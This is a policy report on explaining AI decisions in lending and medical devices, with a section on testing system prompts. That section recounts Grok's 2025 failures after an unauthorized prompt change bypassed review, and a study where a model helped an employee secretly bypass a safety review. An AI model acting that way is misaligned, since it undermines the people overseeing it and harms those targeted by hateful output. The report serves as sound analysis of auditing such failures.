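CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025), which covered credit scoring models with more than a thousand inputs, opens by stating that federal consumer financial law has no "advanced technology" exception. Examiners questioned whether lenders' methods identified the true principal reasons for refusal, and told lenders to test those methods. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Highlights Fair Lending Risks in Advanced Credit Scoring Models* (2025), a law firm's commentary, called these instructions the agency's clearest so far on deriving refusal reasons from machine learning models. The firm also noted the agency's continuing doubts about data not directly linked to an applicant's financial behaviour, because such data can stand in for race or another protected characteristic.

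In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), the non-profit FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford tested explanation tools from seven companies, along with free ones including SHAP, on credit models of varying complexity. They checked whether changing the inputs a tool identified would lower the model's estimate of default risk. Some tools did well even on complex models, but quality varied, and none was best on every test.

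That was encouraging for models that take a fixed table of inputs, but later work has been less favourable. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva, in *On the Failings of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2024), constructed small classifiers in which an irrelevant input received a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. A correctly calculated Shapley value can therefore point to the wrong reason, although these cases were deliberately chosen and don't show how often this happens in lending.

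A language model can now read an applicant's file as text and write its own reasons for a refusal, so a lender may be tempted to skip the attribution tool and paste those reasons into the letter. With the models in the mortgage experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, that letter could have listed only debt and income when the neighbourhood had changed the result. Regulation B requires the reasons in such a letter to be accurate, just as it does when they come from a scorecard.

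### Whether lenders should use simpler models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks regulators should avoid the problem instead of trying to improve the tools. Her 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for replacing black boxes with interpretable models. A black box is a model that is too complicated for a person to follow or that its owner keeps secret. An interpretable model, such as a scorecard or a short list of rules, is one whose workings a person can read directly.

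Her main argument is that a separate explanation of a black box cannot be faithful in every case. If it always matched the model, it would amount to the same model in readable form, and the lender could use it instead of the original. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and applicants cannot tell whether theirs is one of the wrong ones.

Rudin disputes the usual defence of black boxes, that they predict better. With structured data and meaningful inputs, Rudin argues, they often have little or no advantage over readable models once someone has prepared the data well. Many different models tend to fit such data about equally well, and a large collection of good models is likely to include at least one that people can understand. For a 2018 competition on home equity loans, Rudin's team built a readable model that was about as accurate as the black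 boxes.

She suggests two rules. The stronger would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone who sells or introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are on the same task.

*Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), by Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess, is the most developed reply. They model a regulator who can learn only a limited amount about a lender's algorithm. Requiring fully transparent models makes predictions less accurate, and in their analysis this is inefficient if the lender's aims are close enough to the regulator's and the best predictor is complex enough. Using consumer lending data, they found that complex models did better than simple, transparent ones when scrutiny targeted a particular concern, such as racial disparities. Explainers that summarise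 a model's average behaviour, as many do, were generally a poor basis for regulation.

The reply is a strong account of what a regulator needs, but it helps an individual applicant less, because the applicant's letter must be accurate however well the model performs on average. Rudin's case is also weaker for text, because no readable model can interpret bank statements and letters from employers as well as a language model can. A lender could use a language model to extract the facts and a scorecard to make the decision. The reasons would then come from a system that anybody can inspect, and the applicant could correct any fact that the language model had misread.

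Rudin's weaker rule looks easier to justify than her stronger one. Training a scorecard on the lender's old files takes little effort, and comparing it with the lender's model would show how much accuracy, if any, the lender gains by using a model it has trouble explaining. Neither rule would end the dispute over which reasons count as principal, because the main reason for refusal can change with the comparison group even when the model is fully interpretable, as it does for the scorecard with a pass mark of 150.

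### The law after the withdrawn circulars

Between 2022 and 2025, the CFPB published two circulars giving its view of how these rules apply to AI. Under Circular 2022-03, lenders could not lawfully use a model if they could not explain it well enough to give specific and accurate reasons. CU Times' *CFPB Issues Warning to Lenders Using AI for Credit Decisioning* (2022) quotes the agency as rejecting the excuse that a technology is "too complicated, too opaque in its decision-making, or too new".

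Circular 2023-03 addressed whether lenders could explain a credit decision just by ticking a reason on the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms, as they had been doing. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) summarised the agency's answer as "in many circumstances, no". For example, if a model marked an applicant down for her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague. If a lender cut a credit limit because of where a customer shopped, "purchasing history" would probably not be enough.

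The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, though many web pages still cite them as current guidance. The withdrawal matters less than it may appear, because circulars told the agency's own staff how to read the law. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024) and similar notices state that they do not impose legal requirements on anyone outside the agency. When the 2022 circular came out, Elizabeth Sullivan of CUNA, a trade association for credit unions, said it contained no new interpretation of Regulation B.

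The regulation and its official interpretation remain in place and still require specific reasons that match the factors actually used. A lender whose model is too opaque to yield such reasons therefore has the same legal problem as before. The withdrawal matters more for vague labels, because a lender now has a better argument that a short label is enough. The 2023 circular required details about "purchasing history", while the official interpretation accepts "length of residence" with nothing added.

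The CFPB amended Regulation B on 22 April 2026. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists three changes, none of which affects refusal notices:

- The agency removed the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful because it harmed one group more than others, and declared that the Act does not recognise this kind of liability.
- It narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying.
- It restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

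The CFPB's Regulation B rule has an effective date of 21 July 2026, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. The National Fair Housing Alliance challenges the rule in its complaint in *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026). Its fellow plaintiffs include SolasAI, one of the companies whose tools FinRegLab had tested.

Section 1002.9 survived, but the rules around it changed. The CFPB no longer has the effects test as a legal basis under this Act to look for differences between groups that no single letter can reveal. A second rule, from 1 May 2026, removed the reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans. Business owners are still entitled to reasons under Regulation B, but the agency will not receive those reasons in bulk, which would have helped it notice unusual patterns.

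### What bank supervisors expect

Consumer law protects the applicant, but bank supervisors also worry about the bank, which can lose money on a model that nobody there understands. They call this model risk, and their guidance covers how banks should build, check and monitor their models.

*Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), reviewed such guidance in Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most of it relies on explainability without mentioning it. Boards must understand the models well enough to challenge them, documents must set out each model's logic and limits, and independent staff must judge whether its design is sound. A bank would struggle to meet those expectations with a deep neural network or a language model, especially one bought from another company. The tools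 that might help can be inaccurate, give unstable results and produce misleading explanations.

One proposal is for supervisors to let a bank use a complex model with limited explainability if it performs better and other safeguards keep the risk under control. If the model calculates how much capital the bank must hold, supervisors could restrict it to certain types of risk or set a minimum for the figure it produces.

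Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also summarise options for insurers from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors. An insurer could use only simple models, or use a complex one only to check and refine a simple one. It could use a complex model with a tool such as SHAP, as long as it recognises the tool's limits. Where the risk is high or the tool is inadequate, it could return to a simpler model. For systems that remain hard to explain, it could add human oversight and tighter control of the data, and document both.

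This approach makes sense for capital calculations, since a floor limits the damage from a bad model even if nobody can say why the model went wrong. It works poorly for refusals, because better predictions and a capital floor protect the bank but don't give an applicant the reasons she was refused a loan. Regulation B has no exception for accurate but unexplained models, so an American lender cannot offer other safeguards in place of reasons.

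On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced the 2011 American guidance that the paper reviewed, as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. The new text is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* lists measures of interpretability and comparison with other models as practical ways to assess a model's design. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices.

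It also excludes generative and agentic AI, so it would cover a bank that screened applications with a conventional machine learning model but not one that used a language model, like the lender in the running example. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued an accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026). In it, the office promised a request for public comment on banks' use of AI and cancelled its 1997 guidance for examining credit scoring models.

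The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a framework for its examiners. The title follows an executive order that uses "super intelligence" for what earlier law called artificial intelligence. The framework covers credit decisions and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. Its central principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is.

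The OCC's framework lists explainability as one of several factors a bank may consider when it rates the risk of a particular use of AI. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no enforceable requirements and leaves banks' existing legal duties unchanged, but acknowledges that opaque systems can make an outcome harder to explain.

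Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the framework does not address AI models that turn down creditworthy people without a clear reason. Its AI director, Evan LeFlore, asked how a bank could claim that its processes were credible if "a lender can't explain why an AI model denied an applicant credit." The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Regulation B already entitles refused applicants to specific reasons, but an independent auditor could also rerun refused applications and check whether the reasons in the letters were the ones that led the model to refuse.

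## Medical devices: evidence of performance and a basis clinicians can review

A refusal letter gives one applicant the reasons for one decision, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, mainly wants to know how well a device works across all its intended patients. A manufacturer can therefore bring an AI device to market without being able to explain any single output, if the device performs well enough in testing.

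By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most reached the market through the 510(k) route for moderate-risk devices, which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The comparison covers intended use, technology and test results.

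### What manufacturers disclose

In 2024 the FDA agreed a set of transparency principles with Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). MHRA's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024) defines a device's "logic" as information about how it reached a result, and "explainability" as the degree to which a person can understand an explanation of that logic. The regulators recommend that manufacturers describe:

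- the device's medical purpose, its intended users and patients, and its place in their care
- its performance, benefits and risks
- the data used to train and test it
- its limits, such as known biases, ways it fails and patient groups missing from the data

They also ask for the model's logic, but only when it is available and easy to understand, so a manufacturer that cannot say how its model reaches a result may leave the logic out. An American lender with the same problem could not lawfully send a refusal letter.

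The FDA gives a fuller account in its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which covers what a manufacturer should submit before selling an AI device. *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, lists the draft's nine parts, which run from a description of the device, through data management, model development and validation, to monitoring after sale and a public summary.

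Suppose a company makes software that marks possible pneumonia on chest X-rays. Under the draft, the company would state that the software uses AI, which X-ray machines it works with, who will read its output and what training they need, and how much of the radiologist's work it automates. It would describe the model and how the company developed it. It would also report how well the software performs in different groups of patients, for example by age and sex, and in different kinds of hospital.

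This goes further back in the causal chain than Regulation B does, because it covers the training data and the model's design. But these explanations are global, so a radiologist could read the whole file without learning why the software marked a particular X-ray.

In the draft, FDA (2025) justifies wanting more than accuracy figures by noting that many models are opaque and rely on correlations "that may not map directly to biologically plausible mechanisms of action". It asks manufacturers to collect representative data, test the device on subgroups and tell users about its limits, but not to identify the correlation behind each output.

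The FDA has not finalized the draft. It put the draft on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, then moved it to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even the final version will only recommend approaches, and manufacturers can use others.

### Generative devices

Testing is harder when a device can receive almost any question and write almost any answer. The FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* asked for comments in August 2026 on how to handle such products. It is neither draft nor final guidance. It received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

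The paper rates risk on two scales, how much the software does by itself, from giving information to acting without supervision, and how badly a wrong output could hurt someone. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's summary, gives examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high risk, even though the software only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" to the output does not lower the rating.

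The FDA models its evaluation on the way doctors qualify. The manufacturer would first test the device on benchmarks, which are large sets of standard test cases. Ten kinds of benchmark test such things as whether the device recognises an emergency, admits uncertainty, calculates doses correctly, gives the same answer to a reworded question and works equally well for people with different accents. The manufacturer would then test the device in more realistic conditions, for example by running it silently alongside normal care or having actors play patients. Riskier devices might need a prospective study, which follows patients from the start.

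All ten benchmarks measure behaviour, and none would require a manufacturer to trace an answer to its cause. They test "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed", according to the passage Innolitics quotes. That device presumably includes the system prompt, so a manufacturer that rewrote its prompt after testing would be selling a different device from the one it tested.

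The developer of the underlying general-purpose model could send the FDA a confidential file on the model's architecture, training data origins, known failures in health care and planned updates. Device manufacturers could then refer to the file in their applications without seeing it. But the scheme would be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the manufacturer would still have to evaluate the finished device.

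The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which advises manufacturers, strongly favours this trade because testing before sale is expensive and covers only one version of a model. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA will make this trade, since it has been reluctant to do so for other devices. She also points out that the FDA's paper doesn't explain how a manufacturer should set the requirements that would determine the pass marks.

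Few generative medical devices exist so far. The Congressional Research Service found none that were authorised as of June 2026, while Innolitics describes a language-model product, UpDoc, that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The two sources may define generative devices differently, since UpDoc uses a language model to conduct the conversation but a fixed protocol for the medical decisions.

### The exemption for decision-support software

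Some medical software is exempt from device regulation, and for this exemption the FDA asks for something close to an explanation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software is not a device if it meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from medical information about patients or from sources such as clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision, not replace it. It must also enable the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

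The last condition makes reviewability a substitute for regulation. If a clinician can check the software's advice herself, the FDA does not have to check it for her. In the guidance, which it reissued on 29 January 2026, the FDA recommends that the basis include:

- what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients
- which facts about the patient it needs, why they matter and how good the data must be
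- a plain-language account of the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies
- relevant facts about this patient, including anything missing or unexpected in the record

This applies no matter how complex the software is, and even when its details are trade secrets. The FDA also warns against information overload and recommends putting the most relevant facts first.

Urgent uses cannot qualify, because a clinician would have no time for a review. The FDA cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, which increases under time pressure. In the agency's examples, small changes to a product can alter its status.

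| Software | Treatment under the guidance | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks approved cancer drugs using published studies, and shows the studies and how they match the patient | Not a device | A clinician can read the studies |
| Estimates long-term heart risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | A clinician can weigh familiar facts without hurry |
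| Estimates the same risk for the next 24 hours | Device | Too urgent for a proper review |
| Adds genetic variants with no established relevance | Device | A clinician could not judge what they show |
| Drafts a summary from a radiologist's written findings | The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The radiologist revises and signs it |
| Produces the findings from the image itself | Device | The law excludes image analysis |

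For the cancer drugs, the basis does explain the software's ranking. The clinician sees the studies, the facts about her patient and how they match, and she could reach the same ranking by hand. If the software used a study of patients much younger than hers, she would notice.

For a trained model, the word "basis" covers much less. A developer can describe the general method as "machine learning techniques", summarise the training data and report the validation results. A clinician would learn how much to trust the model on average, but not which facts led to its recommendation for this patient. The FDA says that seeing how the logic applied to the patient "will aid" understanding. Its examples are matching a patient to a guideline and comparing a patient with a reference database. It doesn't explain what would serve the same purpose for a model with millions of weights, or ask for a test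 of whether the displayed reasons are faithful.

### Experiments with clinicians

The exemption rests on the assumption that clinicians will catch bad recommendations if they can review the basis for them. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested a version of this assumption in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023.

In one study, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states read short descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. They judged two cases unaided. In six more, they saw a model's estimates, and about half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

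Three of those six cases came with estimates from an ordinary model, and three with estimates from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted areas irrelevant to pneumonia, such as low-density bone, so a clinician who looked carefully could have noticed that something was wrong.

| What the clinicians saw | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
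|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Ordinary model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased model, and the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a modest benefit remains possible. The cases were part of an online survey, so nobody's health depended on the answers. Still, the result offers little support for using heat maps as a safeguard.

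A different display might do better. *Care to Explain?* (Drew Prinster and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds in a study of 220 physicians reading chest X-rays with AI advice. One marked the suspicious region on the patient's own X-ray, and the other showed similar images from past cases. Marking the region made correct advice more effective but did not protect physicians against wrong advice. When the advice was correct, physicians who saw the marked region were right 92.8% of the time, against 85.3% for those who saw past cases. When it was wrong, they were right 23.6% of the time, against 26.1%.

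Hur and colleagues (2025) tested SHAP, the tool that lenders use to divide a score among input factors, on 63 surgeons and other physicians deciding how much blood to prepare for an operation. The physicians gave an answer, saw the model's advice and could then revise their answer. The researchers measured how far each physician moved towards the advice, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). The average was 0.50 with the advice alone, 0.61 with a SHAP chart and 0.73 when the chart came with an explanation in clinical language.

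That is a large effect on acceptance, but acceptance is only desirable when the advice is right. A manufacturer who wanted to sell more software would welcome the same numbers whether or not the advice was right.

The most favourable recent result comes from dermatology. Chanda and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images of moles and melanomas with two AI systems, one of which explained its answers using the visual signs that dermatologists look for. Accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with the explanations. They may have helped because a dermatologist who reads that a mole has an irregular border can look at the border, whereas a heat map over a lung contains no such claim to check.

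Written advice from a language model contains many claims that a doctor could check, but doctors do not always check them. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 physicians who had completed a course on using AI to diagnose six cases with a language model's recommendations. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half the physicians, who scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. The trial did not isolate the effect of the written reasons, but it shows that training and readable text are not enough to make a review reliable.

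### Validation and the faults it misses

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021, in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, that explanations would help less than hoped in patient care. The article points out that a heat map shows which part of an image influenced a model's output, but not which feature in that part mattered. If the map highlights the lower left lung, the clinician has to guess whether the model responded to fluid, the edge of the heart or a meaningless texture, and people tend to assume it was something clinically relevant. Explanation methods can also be wrong and usually come without accuracy figures, so the clinician has to judge the reliability of the explanation as well as that of the model's output.

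The three instead recommend thorough validation on many kinds of patients and at hospitals that did not supply the training data. Similarly, because trials have shown that they work, doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism is partly unknown.

The clinician experiments mostly support them. Validation can replace explanation altogether only if it catches the faults that matter, and three well-known cases differ on whether it does.

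In the first case, from 2020, Oakden-Rayner and other colleagues examined a model that detected collapsed lungs on X-rays. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen one without it. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. This model scored 0.87, but many of the patients with collapsed lungs already had a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The model scored 0.94 on patients with a drain and only 0.77 on those without one, who were the patients it was most important to find.

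Ordinary performance testing exposed this fault without anyone examining the model's internals, but only after somebody suspected the drains and labelled them by hand. A manufacturer that reported results only by age, sex and ethnicity would have missed it.

In the second case, John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained models to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two sources, the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The best model scored 0.931 on new images from those sources and 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana. Testing elsewhere, as Ghassemi and colleagues recommend, was enough to reveal a problem.

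The researchers looked at what the models relied on. Heat maps highlighted the corners of images, where technicians place metal markers that differ between hospitals. A separate model could identify an image's source more than 99.9% of the time. The source helped predict pneumonia because about 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed it, compared with only about 1% of the others. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every other image, without examining the lungs, would score about 0.86. External testing revealed the drop in performance, and examining the model gave engineers a likely cause to fix.

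Validation would probably have found no problem in the asthma case, which Rich Caruana and colleagues describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another system, trained on the same data, produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

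The pattern was real because hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have withheld the treatment that kept them alive. The researchers reasoned that the neural network had probably learned the same pattern, so they decided not to use the network on patients.

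Accuracy figures could not have revealed the fault, because the prediction was correct for patients with asthma. The model would have passed a test on that subgroup, and it would have passed at another hospital too if doctors there also gave these patients extra care. The hospital needed to know what would happen if it changed the treatment, but the data showed only how patients fared under the usual treatment. A randomised trial of the model in use could have revealed the fault, but possibly only after patients had died.

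Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on 14,199 pneumonia patients. It was about as accurate as the best black-box models they tried, and it too treated asthma as protective. It also predicted lower risk for people with a history of heart disease or chest pain, probably for the same reason. Because each factor had its own graph, a doctor could find these effects and correct or remove them.

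Researchers with time, data and the ability to test a suspicion found the faults in these cases. Ghassemi and colleagues accept explanations as a way for developers and auditors to find such problems. The clinicians in Jabbour's study saw one heat map at a time and had nothing to compare it with. An FDA reviewer is much closer to the researchers' position. A requirement to report which factors a model relies on, and to have doctors check them for effects like the asthma rule, would therefore be more useful for the application file than for the clinician's screen. A manufacturer that does want to show explanations on the screen could test them as Jabbour did, by including wrong recommendations and counting how many the clinicians catch.

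## System prompts, run records and the model's written reasoning

Researchers found the asthma rule by training a second, readable model on the same patients' data. Checking a suspicion about a system prompt takes much less work because it requires no retraining.

### Replacing one instruction

The tester keeps the model version, the application and the settings the same, including the one that controls how random the answers are. The tester runs the application many times with the original prompt and counts the refusals, then removes one instruction, or replaces it with a neutral one of similar length, and repeats the runs. If the refusal rate changes by more than chance would explain, the instruction affected how often the model refused.

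Suppose the lender tests two sentences of its prompt on the applicant with the 47% debt ratio, with 50 runs for each version.

| System prompt | Refusals in 50 runs | Change | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 (90%) | | |
| "Take a cautious view of existing debt" replaced | 6 (12%) | −78 points | ±12 points |
| "Write in plain English" replaced | 41 (82%) | −8 points | ±14 points |

The margin reflects sampling noise and is roughly 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*], where *p* and *q* are the two refusal rates and *n* is the number of runs of each version. The sentence about debt clearly affects the refusal rate. Replacing the sentence about plain English may have cut refusals by as much as 22 points, raised them by as much as 6, or had no effect. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs, so the lender would need about 570 runs of each version to measure an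 8-point change to within 4 points.

Rare behaviour is harder to rule out. If something never happens in 50 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 6%. A chatbot that posts millions of replies can cause a scandal with behaviour that occurs once in a thousand replies, and it would take about 3,000 clean runs to rule out that rate. A tester who tries 20 harmless sentences should expect about one of them to seem important by chance, and should repeat any positive result with fresh runs.

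*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of test. An AI investigator searches a model's responses for odd behaviour, then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each of which edits the prompt and samples new responses. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. An investigation cost about $1 to $2.

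In another case, a model helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review, and the investigator traced this to an instruction in the system prompt to be "direct, honest, and bold". Few people would have predicted this effect from reading the prompt, which is a good reason to test instructions as well as disclose them.

Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as effective if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 points and as ineffective if the change was 15 points or less. They excluded everything in between. That works for research on clear-cut causes, but it would have excluded the 20.6-point gap in the New York mortgage experiment. An authority looking for discrimination needs a lower threshold and many more runs.

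A backup instruction can also hide the effect of another instruction. If the vendor's hidden instructions include "Treat high leverage as a serious risk", the lender could delete its own sentence about debt and see no change. The tester therefore needs the full text that reached the model, and has to try removing instructions together as well as one at a time.

### Grok in May and July 2025

xAI gave the best-known public explanations of this kind after two failures of Grok on the social network X. The first was the May 2025 episode, when Grok brought up "white genocide" even in reply to a question about a baseball player's salary. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, which had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* noted that the company did not say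 who had made the change.

Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI admitted that whoever changed the prompt had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. xAI promised stricter review and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also said it would publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

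The second failure came less than two months later, on 8 July, when Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company had updated code that ran before the model received a post. The update added old instructions to the prompt, where they stayed for 16 hours until xAI switched Grok off on X.

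xAI then ran "multiple ablations and experiments", meaning that it removed parts of the instructions to see what changed. It blamed three lines. One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to go along with whatever views a thread already contained, including hateful ones.

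xAI deleted the old instructions, published the new prompt and apologised. A repost of its full statement, *groks instructies*, lists all of the dozen or so instructions that the update had added. It also says that xAI simulated the threads that had triggered the problem to confirm that it was gone.

This explanation was more useful than the one in May because it named particular lines and described a test. It explained well why Grok's behaviour changed on 8 July and identified something xAI could fix the same day. But it included no counts, so nobody outside the company could tell whether removing the three lines cut hateful replies from 30% to zero or from 3% to 1%. Anyone checking the result independently would need the same version of Grok and the same threads.

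The episode also showed the limits of publishing prompts. Anyone relying on the public file would probably have missed the old instructions, because code elsewhere in the system added them. The public could instead see a line that xAI had added over the 4 July weekend, telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Many people blamed that line, and xAI deleted it, but it was not among the three that the company later identified. A regulator that requests system prompts, as under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, should therefore ask for the assembled text that the model received.

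Above all, xAI did not explain why Grok responded to these instructions, which told it to be blunt and engaging, by invoking Hitler. Before xAI's full statement appeared, Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, argued that a change in training was a likelier cause than a system prompt. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, he said that if one line in a prompt had been the only safeguard against Nazi rhetoric, it would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape".

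Messing and xAI could both be right. The added instructions explain why Grok behaved this way on 8 July rather than 6 July. Grok's training may explain why those instructions led to praise for Hitler rather than ordinary rudeness. xAI could have tested this by giving the same instructions and threads to other models. If those models had been rude but not hateful, xAI could have concluded that Grok's training was part of the cause.

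In a third case from the same month, there was no offending instruction to remove. When users asked Grok 4 about subjects such as abortion or the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, it often searched for the opinions of Elon Musk, xAI's founder. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported that Grok 4 had no official instruction to follow Musk's opinions. According to xAI's explanation, which the computer scientist Simon Willison reposted (Willison, 2025), the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had made it, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. xAI responded by changing the prompt. Because a new instruction can stop behaviour that no earlier instruction caused, a successful fix to the prompt does not show that the prompt was at fault.

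### Records of what an agent did

During the May incident, Grok told one user that it had been "instructed by my creators at xAI" to address the topic, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. It also gave a researcher what it said was the text of the changed prompt. Platformer warned against believing this, because chatbots make things up. Grok's explanation happened to resemble xAI's, but only a saved copy of the prompt could have confirmed it.

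An agent needs a fuller record because any of its steps can affect the result. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) recommends structured records of an agent's tool calls, memory use, intermediate decisions and observations. It calls a standard format a priority and compares it to operating system logs of programs' requests.

Suppose the lender turns its model into an agent that collects documents, uses an outside service to read bank statements and drafts the refusal letter. Another applicant earns $5,000 a month. A usable record of her case would look something like this.

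| Part of the record | Entry | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Model version, settings and the full prompt, including the vendor's instructions | Run the same system again |
| Inputs | The application and its attachments | Look for errors and missing pages |
| Tool calls | The service reported debt payments of $2,350 a month | Check the figure against the bank's |
| Approvals | A loan officer confirmed the refusal after 40 seconds | Judge whether anyone reviewed it properly |
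| Outcome | The agent sent a refusal letter | Find others who received one for the same reason |

The service had included $450 a month for a car loan that she had paid off. Her true payments were $1,900, or 38% of her income, so she should have been approved. Asked for its reason, the model would probably write that her debt payments were 47% of her income. That could be a faithful account of how it reached its recommendation, but it would not help the investigator, because the mistake happened before the model received the figure. With the record, the investigator can find the wrong figure, replace it with $1,900 and run the case again.

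Syed and colleagues expect that compliance with European explanation rules will depend more on reconstructing inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes than on showing an agent's written reasoning. That seems right, because an investigator can check each entry against something outside the model, such as the bank's figures or the officer's recollection. But the record shows only the order of events, not which of them mattered, so the investigator still has to change an entry and rerun the case. It also holds a lot of personal information, which the lender must protect and eventually delete.

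### Tests of written reasoning

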